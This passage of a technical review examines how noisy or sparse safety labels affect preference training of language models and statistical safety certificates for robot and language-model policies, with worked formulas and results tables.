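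| Training method | None reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 69.1 |
| rDPO | 57.8 | 59.0 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Dr.DPO | 17.0 | 19.9 | 24.6 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 13.0 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

When 30 per cent of the comparisons were reversed, DPO lost almost three-quarters of its improvement over the untrained model. A second automatic judge rated far fewer answers unsafe (for DPO without reversals, 19 per cent compared with the first judge's 57 per cent), but DPO lost a similar share of its improvement on that judge's ratings.

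Under the rule for uniform noise, 26,900 comparisons with 30 per cent errors are about as informative as 4,300 correct ones. Liu and colleagues didn't train on 4,300 unaltered comparisons, so we can't tell whether the loss was larger than the rule predicts. The original comparisons also contain human mistakes. If 10 per cent of the comparisons were already wrong, reversing 30 per cent at random would have raised the error rate to 34 per cent.

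The training method made more difference than the errors. CompassDPO produced fewer unsafe answers with 30 per cent of comparisons reversed than DPO did with none. The errors still raised CompassDPO's rate of unsafe answers by about 70 per cent and nearly doubled Dr.DPO's. The table has one figure for each setting and no measure of variation between runs. It also covers only unsafe answers, so a method could score well by refusing more often. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CompassDPO doesn't specifically address needless refusals.

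In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), reversing up to 40 per cent of safety comparisons also made models trained with DPO markedly less safe. The version of the paper's own method that best resisted these errors took its targets from a separately trained reward model. That model helps as a second labeller would, because it learned from other feedback and doesn't share the added errors.

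### A training loss that expects mistakes

DPO and ordinary reward models minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the labels. Let Δ be the model's score for the answer a person preferred, minus its score for the other answer. The ordinary loss for that comparison is

−log σ(Δ)

If the model strongly favors the response that the person rejected, Δ is far below zero and the comparison has nearly the largest possible influence on the next update. A wrong label on an easy case often makes Δ this low, so some of the worst labels have the most influence on training.

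Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, change the loss to allow for errors. Suppose labellers reverse a share η of all comparisons. The probability of the label they record is then

(1 − η)σ(Δ) + ησ(−Δ) = (1 − η)(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1), where a = η / (1 − η)

The first term covers correct labels and the second covers reversed ones. The factor 1 − η is the same for every comparison and has no effect on training, so the new loss is

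−log[(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)]

With η = 0.2, a is 0.25. When the model does not yet favour either response (Δ = 0), the comparison has 60 per cent of its usual influence. When the model strongly favours the response labelled as worse (Δ = −5), the comparison's influence is 0.02 instead of the usual 0.99. Early in training the model therefore learns from nearly all the labels, but later, labels that contradict what it has learned from the rest have little effect. CompassDPO also weakens comparisons whose labels strongly conflict with the model's preferences. It limits the influence of the largest losses throughout training and, after the first 30 per cent, partly reverses the labels of a few such comparisons.

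The designer has to choose η without knowing the true error rate. An earlier corrected loss, rDPO, introduced in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), needs an accurate estimate of that rate. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss still has the right solution if the estimate is too high, as long as it stays below one half.

That proof assumes that one answer in each pair is certainly better. If 70 per cent of people prefer one answer, everyone reports their preference correctly, and the designer sets η to 0.3, the new loss treats the other 30 per cent of labels as errors. The model learns that the first answer is certainly better, so the correction removes real disagreement along with the noise.

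It also assumes the same error rate for every pair. Suppose labellers always approve dangerous medical advice when it sounds confident. Their labels agree, so they show no sign of error. If one careful labeller then rejects such an answer, the new loss may discount the only correct label, much as a majority vote can erase a small hazard.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested both random and systematic errors, though not with Wang and colleagues' loss. In one version the researchers reversed comparisons at random, and in the other they chose which to reverse by answer length, creating a preference for shorter answers. When they reversed 20 per cent or more by length, Dr.DPO ranked new pairs less accurately than plain DPO. A method designed to tolerate errors can therefore be worse than no correction when the errors are systematic. In safety training, a preference for short answers could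 also favour refusals. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates each pair's error rate from its features, but those features have to include whatever is misleading the labellers.

### Requests near the boundary

Some requests mention harmful material for a good reason. Under the example policy that Mu and colleagues used, a model should refuse to write hate speech but should help someone classify or summarise it. They included such requests in training so the model would learn the difference.

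They also had both people and an automatic system decide how the model should respond to each request. Of the 3,230 requests that the system marked as safe to answer, people agreed on 85 per cent and wanted a different response to the other 480 or so. They agreed on 90 per cent of the requests that the system marked for firm refusal, and on 96 per cent of those it marked for a gentler refusal, such as requests from people describing thoughts of self-harm. People and the system therefore put the boundary in noticeably different places when applying the same written policy, though these figures don't show which was right.

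Careful annotators can also make the same mistake. For requests about self-harm, some annotators preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries.

Random reversals are a poor imitation of these errors. Liu and colleagues may reverse a comparison between a clear refusal and instructions for a violent crime, which few people would get wrong. The same number of mistakes on close calls might do less damage overall but shift the boundary more consistently. Researchers could test this with a language-model equivalent of COLLIE's band of random labels, using a cost model to find answers with scores near zero, reversing only those labels, and counting both harmful answers and needless refusals.

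### Written rules and a model as grader

Mu and colleagues replaced most of the human safety ratings with rules. They broke their policy into simple yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it contains an apology, refuses the request or judges the user. A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward for an answer is then

reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

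Each φ is a probability based on the grader's answers, and each w is a weight. The researchers automatically generated good and bad responses and adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked them as the policy required. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes far less data than training a reward model.

For this method, people labelled 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions. The unit matters here, as it does in label budgets for robots, because each answer required a judgement on every relevant statement. The method also relied on a large language model and on a helpfulness score learned from many other human comparisons.

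Its medium-sized model produced unsafe content in 5.5 per cent of answers and refused 6.3 per cent of safe requests. The model trained on 518 ordinary ratings produced unsafe content about as often but refused 28.5 per cent of safe requests. The rules helped because they penalise a needless refusal whenever the model produces one during training, even if no annotator has rated a similar case.

The model trained on the full set of human ratings was still the safest. On 790 unsafe requests from real users, it gave unsafe answers to between 0.2 and 1.2 per cent, depending on which automatic tool judged the answers, compared with between 4 and 5 per cent for the large model trained with rules. Mu and colleagues prefer the rules because they led to a higher combined score (97.1 against 91.7), which weights avoiding unsafe content and avoiding needless refusals equally. A designer who considers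 a harmful answer much worse than a needless refusal could reasonably choose the model trained on human ratings.

Under this system, people still wrote the policy, checked the grader against their own labels and evaluated the finished models. The 2026 experiments of Liu and Yang rely on people less directly, since both use human comparisons published in 2023 for training and automatic judges to measure safety.

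Graders make mistakes too. The largest grader Mu and colleagues tried judged 94 per cent of the statements correctly, compared with 75 per cent for the next largest, and models trained with weaker graders refused more safe requests. A grader also tends to repeat its mistakes, so if it mistakes a polite warning for a refusal, it will probably do so for every similar answer. Fixing its instructions corrects all of those scores at once, whereas fixing a misunderstanding among annotators can mean collecting the ratings again.

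But someone has to notice the mistake first. Mu and colleagues used many of the same yes-or-no statements to train and test their models, so an error in the grader could have raised both the reward and the test score. They therefore had researchers judge a sample of answers without knowing which model had written each one.

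## Can few or imperfect labels support a safety guarantee?

A few correct labels can support only a weak guarantee. If nine randomly chosen runs are all safe, a tester can claim with 90 per cent confidence that fewer than a quarter of all runs are unsafe. Claiming with the same confidence that fewer than one in a thousand are unsafe requires 2,302 randomly chosen runs, all safe. If the labeller misses hazards, either claim can be false without the labels showing it.

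### How many labels rule out a rare hazard?

COLLIE learned a usable boundary between safe and unsafe states from 40 labels by assuming that states close to a labelled one usually share its label. A proof that few hazards remain shouldn't depend on that assumption, because it may be false where a hazard lies. The simplest way to prove this is to draw runs at random and count the unsafe ones.

Suppose a share q of the robot's runs is unsafe. One random run is safe with probability 1 − q, so n random runs are all safe with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no unsafe run can claim with 90 per cent confidence that the unsafe share is below q once

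(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.1

The viewing times in the table assume runs of 1,000 steps at 20 steps per second.

| Unsafe share is below | Labels needed, all safe | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 8 minutes |
| 10% | 22 | 18 minutes |
| 1% | 230 | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 32 hours |

For small q the count is about 2.3/q, so a hazard that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many labels. Active querying doesn't reduce this count, because the formula assumes random draws. The 40 segments that COLLIE picks for their novelty therefore prove nothing about the robot's overall behaviour. The claim also covers only the policy that produced the runs, so further training makes the labels outdated.

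One unsafe run raises the number of labels needed for the 1 per cent claim from 230 to 388. If a tester stops at 230 when every run is safe but continues to 388 when exactly one is unsafe, a robot with an unsafe share of exactly 1 per cent has two chances to pass, and passes about 15 per cent of the time instead of 10. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit that stays valid however often the tester checks it and whenever they stop. The limit is on the probability that the next run contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, which is useful to a developer who can fix or plan for the known kinds.

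### A certificate for recorded data

*Certified Safety Curation* includes a test of this kind in its comparison filter. The filter scores recordings using only clip comparisons, so the 200 yes-or-no labels can serve as an independent check. These labels are for trajectories drawn at random from the recordings, and the method uses them to test how much of the data it can safely keep.

At most 25 per cent of the kept trajectories may be unsafe, and the chance of certifying a selection that exceeds this limit must be at most 10 per cent. The method tries twelve cut-offs in a fixed order. The first keeps only the top-scoring 15 per cent of trajectories, which include about 30 of the 200 labelled ones. If slightly more than a quarter of that selection were unsafe, a sample of 30 would contain four or fewer unsafe trajectories just under 10 per cent of the time. The selection therefore passes if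 at most four of the 30 are unsafe.

After a pass, the method tests the next cut-off, which keeps more of the data. It stops at the first failure and certifies the last selection that passed. If the first cut-off fails, it falls back on a cautious selection and reports it as uncertified.

The chance of certifying a bad selection is at most 10 per cent across all twelve tests. To certify one, the method must pass the test at the earliest cut-off whose selection is bad, and the chance of passing that test is at most 10 per cent. This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the scores, so a poor scorer leads to more refusals rather than more false certificates.

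The method's policies were safe on 12 tasks, but it certified selections on only four of them. The paper reports that it issued certificates in 11 per cent of runs overall. When the researchers lowered the permitted unsafe share to 10 per cent, the method hardly ever certified a selection, and at 5 per cent it never did.

### How far to trust a certificate

To check the guarantee, the researchers drew a new set of 200 labels 2,000 times for each of several trained scorers. The table shows averages for six tasks.

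| Task | Attempts that produced a certificate | Attempts that produced a false certificate | Share of certificates that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| Walker2d | 49% | 0.2% | Under 1% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 4.2% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Ant | Under 1% | 0.4% | 100% |

The guarantee held on every task, since false certificates never exceeded 10 per cent of attempts. But attempts include refusals, and someone holding a certificate needs to know what share of issued certificates are false. On PointGoal2 all of them were false, because no cut-off there gives a selection clean enough to justify a certificate. One is issued only when the random labels happen to make the data look better than it is.

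Dividing 10 per cent by the certification rate gives an upper limit on the share of false certificates. If half of all attempts produce a certificate, at most 20 per cent of certificates are false. If only 5 per cent do, the limit is 200 per cent, which is uninformative. The method can estimate its certification rate from the same 200 labels. In the paper's tests, the resulting limit failed only on tasks where fewer than a tenth of attempts produced a certificate.

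More labels help only when the data contains a clean enough selection. On PointGoal1, the cleanest selection is 12 per cent unsafe, and 140 labels give an even chance of a certificate. On CarGoal2, the cleanest selection is 21 per cent unsafe, much closer to the 25 per cent target, and the same chance takes 1,064 labels. Six of the fourteen tasks in this test had no selection below 25 per cent unsafe, so no number of labels would properly certify them.

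### Safe data and unsafe policies

The certificate applies to the data that the policy imitates, not to the policy itself. On Swimmer, 14.5 per cent of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well within the target, yet the trained policy had an average cost of 59 against a limit of 20. On Ant, the selected trajectories missed the target, but the policy's average cost was about 1. One reason for such gaps is that a yes-or-no label does not distinguish a trajectory barely over the limit from one far over it.

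The certified data was still useful to other learning methods. One established method had exceeded the limit by nearly 50 per cent on two navigation tasks. When the researchers retrained it on certified selections from those two tasks and two others, all 36 training runs stayed within the limit.

Certifying the policy itself requires running it. The researchers ran the five Ant policies 100 times each. Their upper bound on the chance of a run going over the limit was 0.5 per cent, which is what the formula above gives for 500 runs with no violation. To bound average cost too, they ran every policy another 2,000 times and recorded the cost as a number. This certified all the policies on ten of the fifteen tasks. Such tests are stronger evidence about a policy than a certificate for its data, but on a real robot, finding a hazard this way would mean having an accident.

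### When the auditor misses hazards

All 200 labels in these experiments were exact, so false certificates stayed within the permitted 10 per cent even when up to 30 per cent of the clip comparisons were reversed. A person checking the trajectories would sometimes label them incorrectly.

Suppose they miss a share f of the unsafe trajectories and raise no false alarms. The unsafe share in their labels is then 1 − f times the true share, so a test that keeps the labelled share below q keeps the true share only below

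q / (1 − f)

If the labels miss 20 per cent of hazards, a hazard rate certified as at most 25 per cent could be as high as 31 per cent. A tester who knows the miss rate, f, can correct for this by testing against 20 per cent instead of 25. For the 1 per cent claim, the correction raises the number of labels needed from 230 to 287, a modest increase.

False alarms cost much more when hazards are rare. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, study how to certify a language model's failure rate when an imperfect automatic judge supplies most of the labels. With a as the false-alarm rate and m as the missed-hazard rate, their corrected cut-off is

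a + (1 − a − m)q

This is the earlier formula for the share of "unsafe" labels, with the target q in place of the true rate. People label a small set correctly. The judge's errors on that set give estimates of a and m, and the test becomes stricter to allow for uncertainty in those estimates.

If the target is 1 per cent and a labeller catches 80 per cent of hazards but raises false alarms on 5 per cent of safe runs, a perfectly safe robot would have 5 per cent of its runs labelled unsafe, and a robot at the target would have 5.75 per cent. Even if the tester knew both error rates exactly, a perfectly safe robot would need about 1,600 labels to have an even chance of passing. If the tester has to estimate the false-alarm rate, the tester needs about 1,360 correctly labelled safe runs by the formula for the same chance, even with unlimited labels from the imperfect labeller. The tester could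 have made the claim directly with 230 correct labels. Imperfect labels are therefore more useful for loose targets than for rare hazards. Feng and colleagues also derive how good the judge must be before their test beats using the human labels alone.

A correction can also fail because a filter changes which hazards remain. The earlier labeller believes that the hole has a radius of 10 when it is really 12. If 60 of 100 recordings are safe, 30 go deep into the hole and 10 enter only its outer ring, this labeller misses 10 of the 40 unsafe recordings, or 25 per cent. If their judgements also train the filter, it may discard the 30 obvious cases and keep the other 70, of which about 14 per cent are unsafe. The labeller would label all 70 safe, so their miss rate would rise from 25 to 100 per cent.

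Thirty random labels from that selection, all "safe", give an upper limit of 7.4 per cent on the unsafe share. Correcting for a 25 per cent miss rate raises the limit to 9.9 per cent, which is still below the true share. That miss rate was correct for the original recordings, but the labeller misses every hazard that passed the filter. Having a second labeller who doesn't share the mistaken belief check the selection would reveal the problem.

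### Random errors make the test refuse

Random labelling errors usually make a certificate harder to get. If 14 per cent of a selection is unsafe and a random 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, 21 per cent of the selection will be labelled unsafe, because there are far more safe cases to mislabel. The chance of finding four or fewer unsafe labels in a sample of 30 drops from 59 per cent to 21 per cent.

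Several recent experiments with language and vision models show the same effect. They use conformal methods, which set a threshold from a labelled sample to keep errors among accepted cases below a limit. The system withholds an answer when a case doesn't meet the threshold. *IntroConformal* (2026) applies such a method to a model's claims about images. With random errors in up to 15 per cent of the labels, the error rate stayed below its limit, but the share of claims withheld rose from 25 to 77 per cent. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), errors in 10 per cent of the labels cut the share of questions answered from 85 to 9 per cent, while violations of the error limit fell from 11 per cent to none. *SCOPE* (2026), which tests automatic judges against human preferences, found that many judges accepted almost nothing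 once 20 per cent of the preferences were wrong.

*SCOPE* describes this as the desirable way to fail, which is fair for random errors. But all three experiments flip labels regardless of direction or difficulty, so they don't test a labeller who tends to miss hazards. *IntroConformal* acknowledges that a systematic bias could produce a threshold that is too permissive. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to recover the correct threshold from noisy labels alone when the noise level is known. Its method assumes that errors depend only on the true label, but boundary noise also depends on the particular case.

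In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person simply stops the robot when a run becomes unsafe. The method builds a warning region around the recorded unsafe states, and the robot switches to a backup mode when it enters that region. The guarantee concerns the share of unsafe states that trigger a warning.

A few examples can be enough because conformal prediction relies on ranking. If nine recorded hazards and one new one are random draws from the same source, each of the ten is equally likely to be the most unusual. A region wide enough to include the most unusual recorded hazard will therefore include the new one at least 90 per cent of the time. With so few examples, the region may also include many safe states, and the guarantee does not cover hazards that the person never stops for.

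### No unsafe action during training

Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, aim for something stronger, an agent that takes no unsafe action even while it is learning. In their algorithm, SABRE, people label actions in states the agent has already reached, including actions it didn't take. When the robot is one step from the rim, a person can label "step forward" as unsafe without the robot having to fall in first.

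SABRE starts with a set of candidate safety rules, such as every possible radius for the hole, and discards each rule that contradicts a label. The agent may take an action only if every remaining rule classes it as safe. Where the rules disagree, the algorithm needs another label, so it trains the agent to reach those states by routes already known to be safe. People label the states between runs. Once little disagreement remains about the states the agent can safely reach, it learns the task using only actions that every remaining rule allows.

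Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the number of labels grows at most as

A · H² · log(1/ε) · log(1/δ) · D

A is the number of possible actions and H is the number of steps in a run. The final policy's reward is at most ε below the best safe policy's, except with probability δ. D combines measures of how complicated the environment and the candidate rules are. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles the factor log(1/ε), while the bound on the number of practice runs grows at least tenfold. Run length matters more, because the factor H² is 40,000 times as large for runs of 1,000 steps as for the 5-step runs on which Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE.

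In that test, which had four actions and 21 underlying situations, SABRE reached nearly the best possible reward over 7,000 runs without taking any unsafe actions. It used labels for about 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it encountered. An ordinary learning algorithm reached a similar reward but took many unsafe actions while learning.

The safety guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The true safety rule must be among the candidates, and the designer must know at least one policy that is always safe, such as standing still. The bound on labels also requires SABRE's learning algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy for any reward. Few methods based on large neural networks have been proven to do this, and the one used in the experiment has not.

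The labeller must also never be wrong. Suppose someone mistakenly labels a step to 11.5 units from the hole's centre as safe. SABRE then discards every radius above 11.5, including the true one of 12. All the remaining rules class that step as safe, so the robot may take it. SABRE requests labels only where the remaining rules disagree, which keeps the number of labels low but also prevents it from correcting the mistake.

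### The price of allowing for noise

Chen and colleagues allow for evaluators who disagree, but their method needs far more answers. They require every version of a language model used in training to keep its average harm within the limit, including the slightly altered versions that the algorithm tries. Training has to start from a model whose average harm is already somewhat below the limit.

Many evaluators judge whether each answer is acceptable. The method assumes that the chance of "acceptable" is σ(margin), where the margin is how far the answer is on the safe side of the limit, so it can estimate the margin from the share of evaluators who accept. If 73 per cent accept, the margin is about 1, and if 52 per cent do, it is only 0.08. The method therefore uses disagreement near the limit, which harms most methods, to measure the margin. As the average margin shrinks, a penalty pushes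 the model away from the limit, and the method restricts each update to using at most half of the remaining margin.

To bring the final model's helpfulness within about e of the best possible, the method needs a number of human answers that grows as

1/e⁸ + d⁵/e⁷

where d is the number of trainable parameters. The first term is the product of about 1/e² updates, 1/e⁴ sampled answers per update and 1/e² evaluators per answer. The middle factor is so large because the method works with margins that shrink in proportion to e, and near the limit it has to measure them to within about e², which takes about 1/e⁴ samples.

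Halving e multiplies the first term by 256, and reducing e tenfold multiplies that term by 100 million. The paper describes this as the leading term and as independent of the model's size, but it is larger than the second term only when e is extremely small. With eight trainable parameters, d⁵ is 32,768, so ignoring constants, the second term is larger until e falls below about 0.00003. These formulas are upper bounds, so they give a sufficient number of answers, not the minimum that any method needs.

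In their experiment, Chen and colleagues trained eight parameters of a 3-billion-parameter language model, using 256 simulated evaluators per question. With a single harm limit, a full run of 300 updates used about 157 million answers. At 7.9 seconds per answer, the pace of the people in the driving trial, giving that many answers would take about 345,000 hours, or more than 170 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

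According to the estimated margins, the method kept every version within the limit in all three training runs. A competing method that enforces the limit only on average over training exceeded it in 43.5 per cent of its versions, but ended up more helpful (2.94 against 2.74, from a starting score of 2.39).

The guarantee depends on evaluators following the assumed formula, as the simulated evaluators did exactly. If real evaluators were all too lenient by 0.5 on the margin scale, a model whose answers were 0.2 over the limit would get 57 per cent approval. The algorithm would then calculate that the answers were 0.3 within the limit, however many labels it collected.
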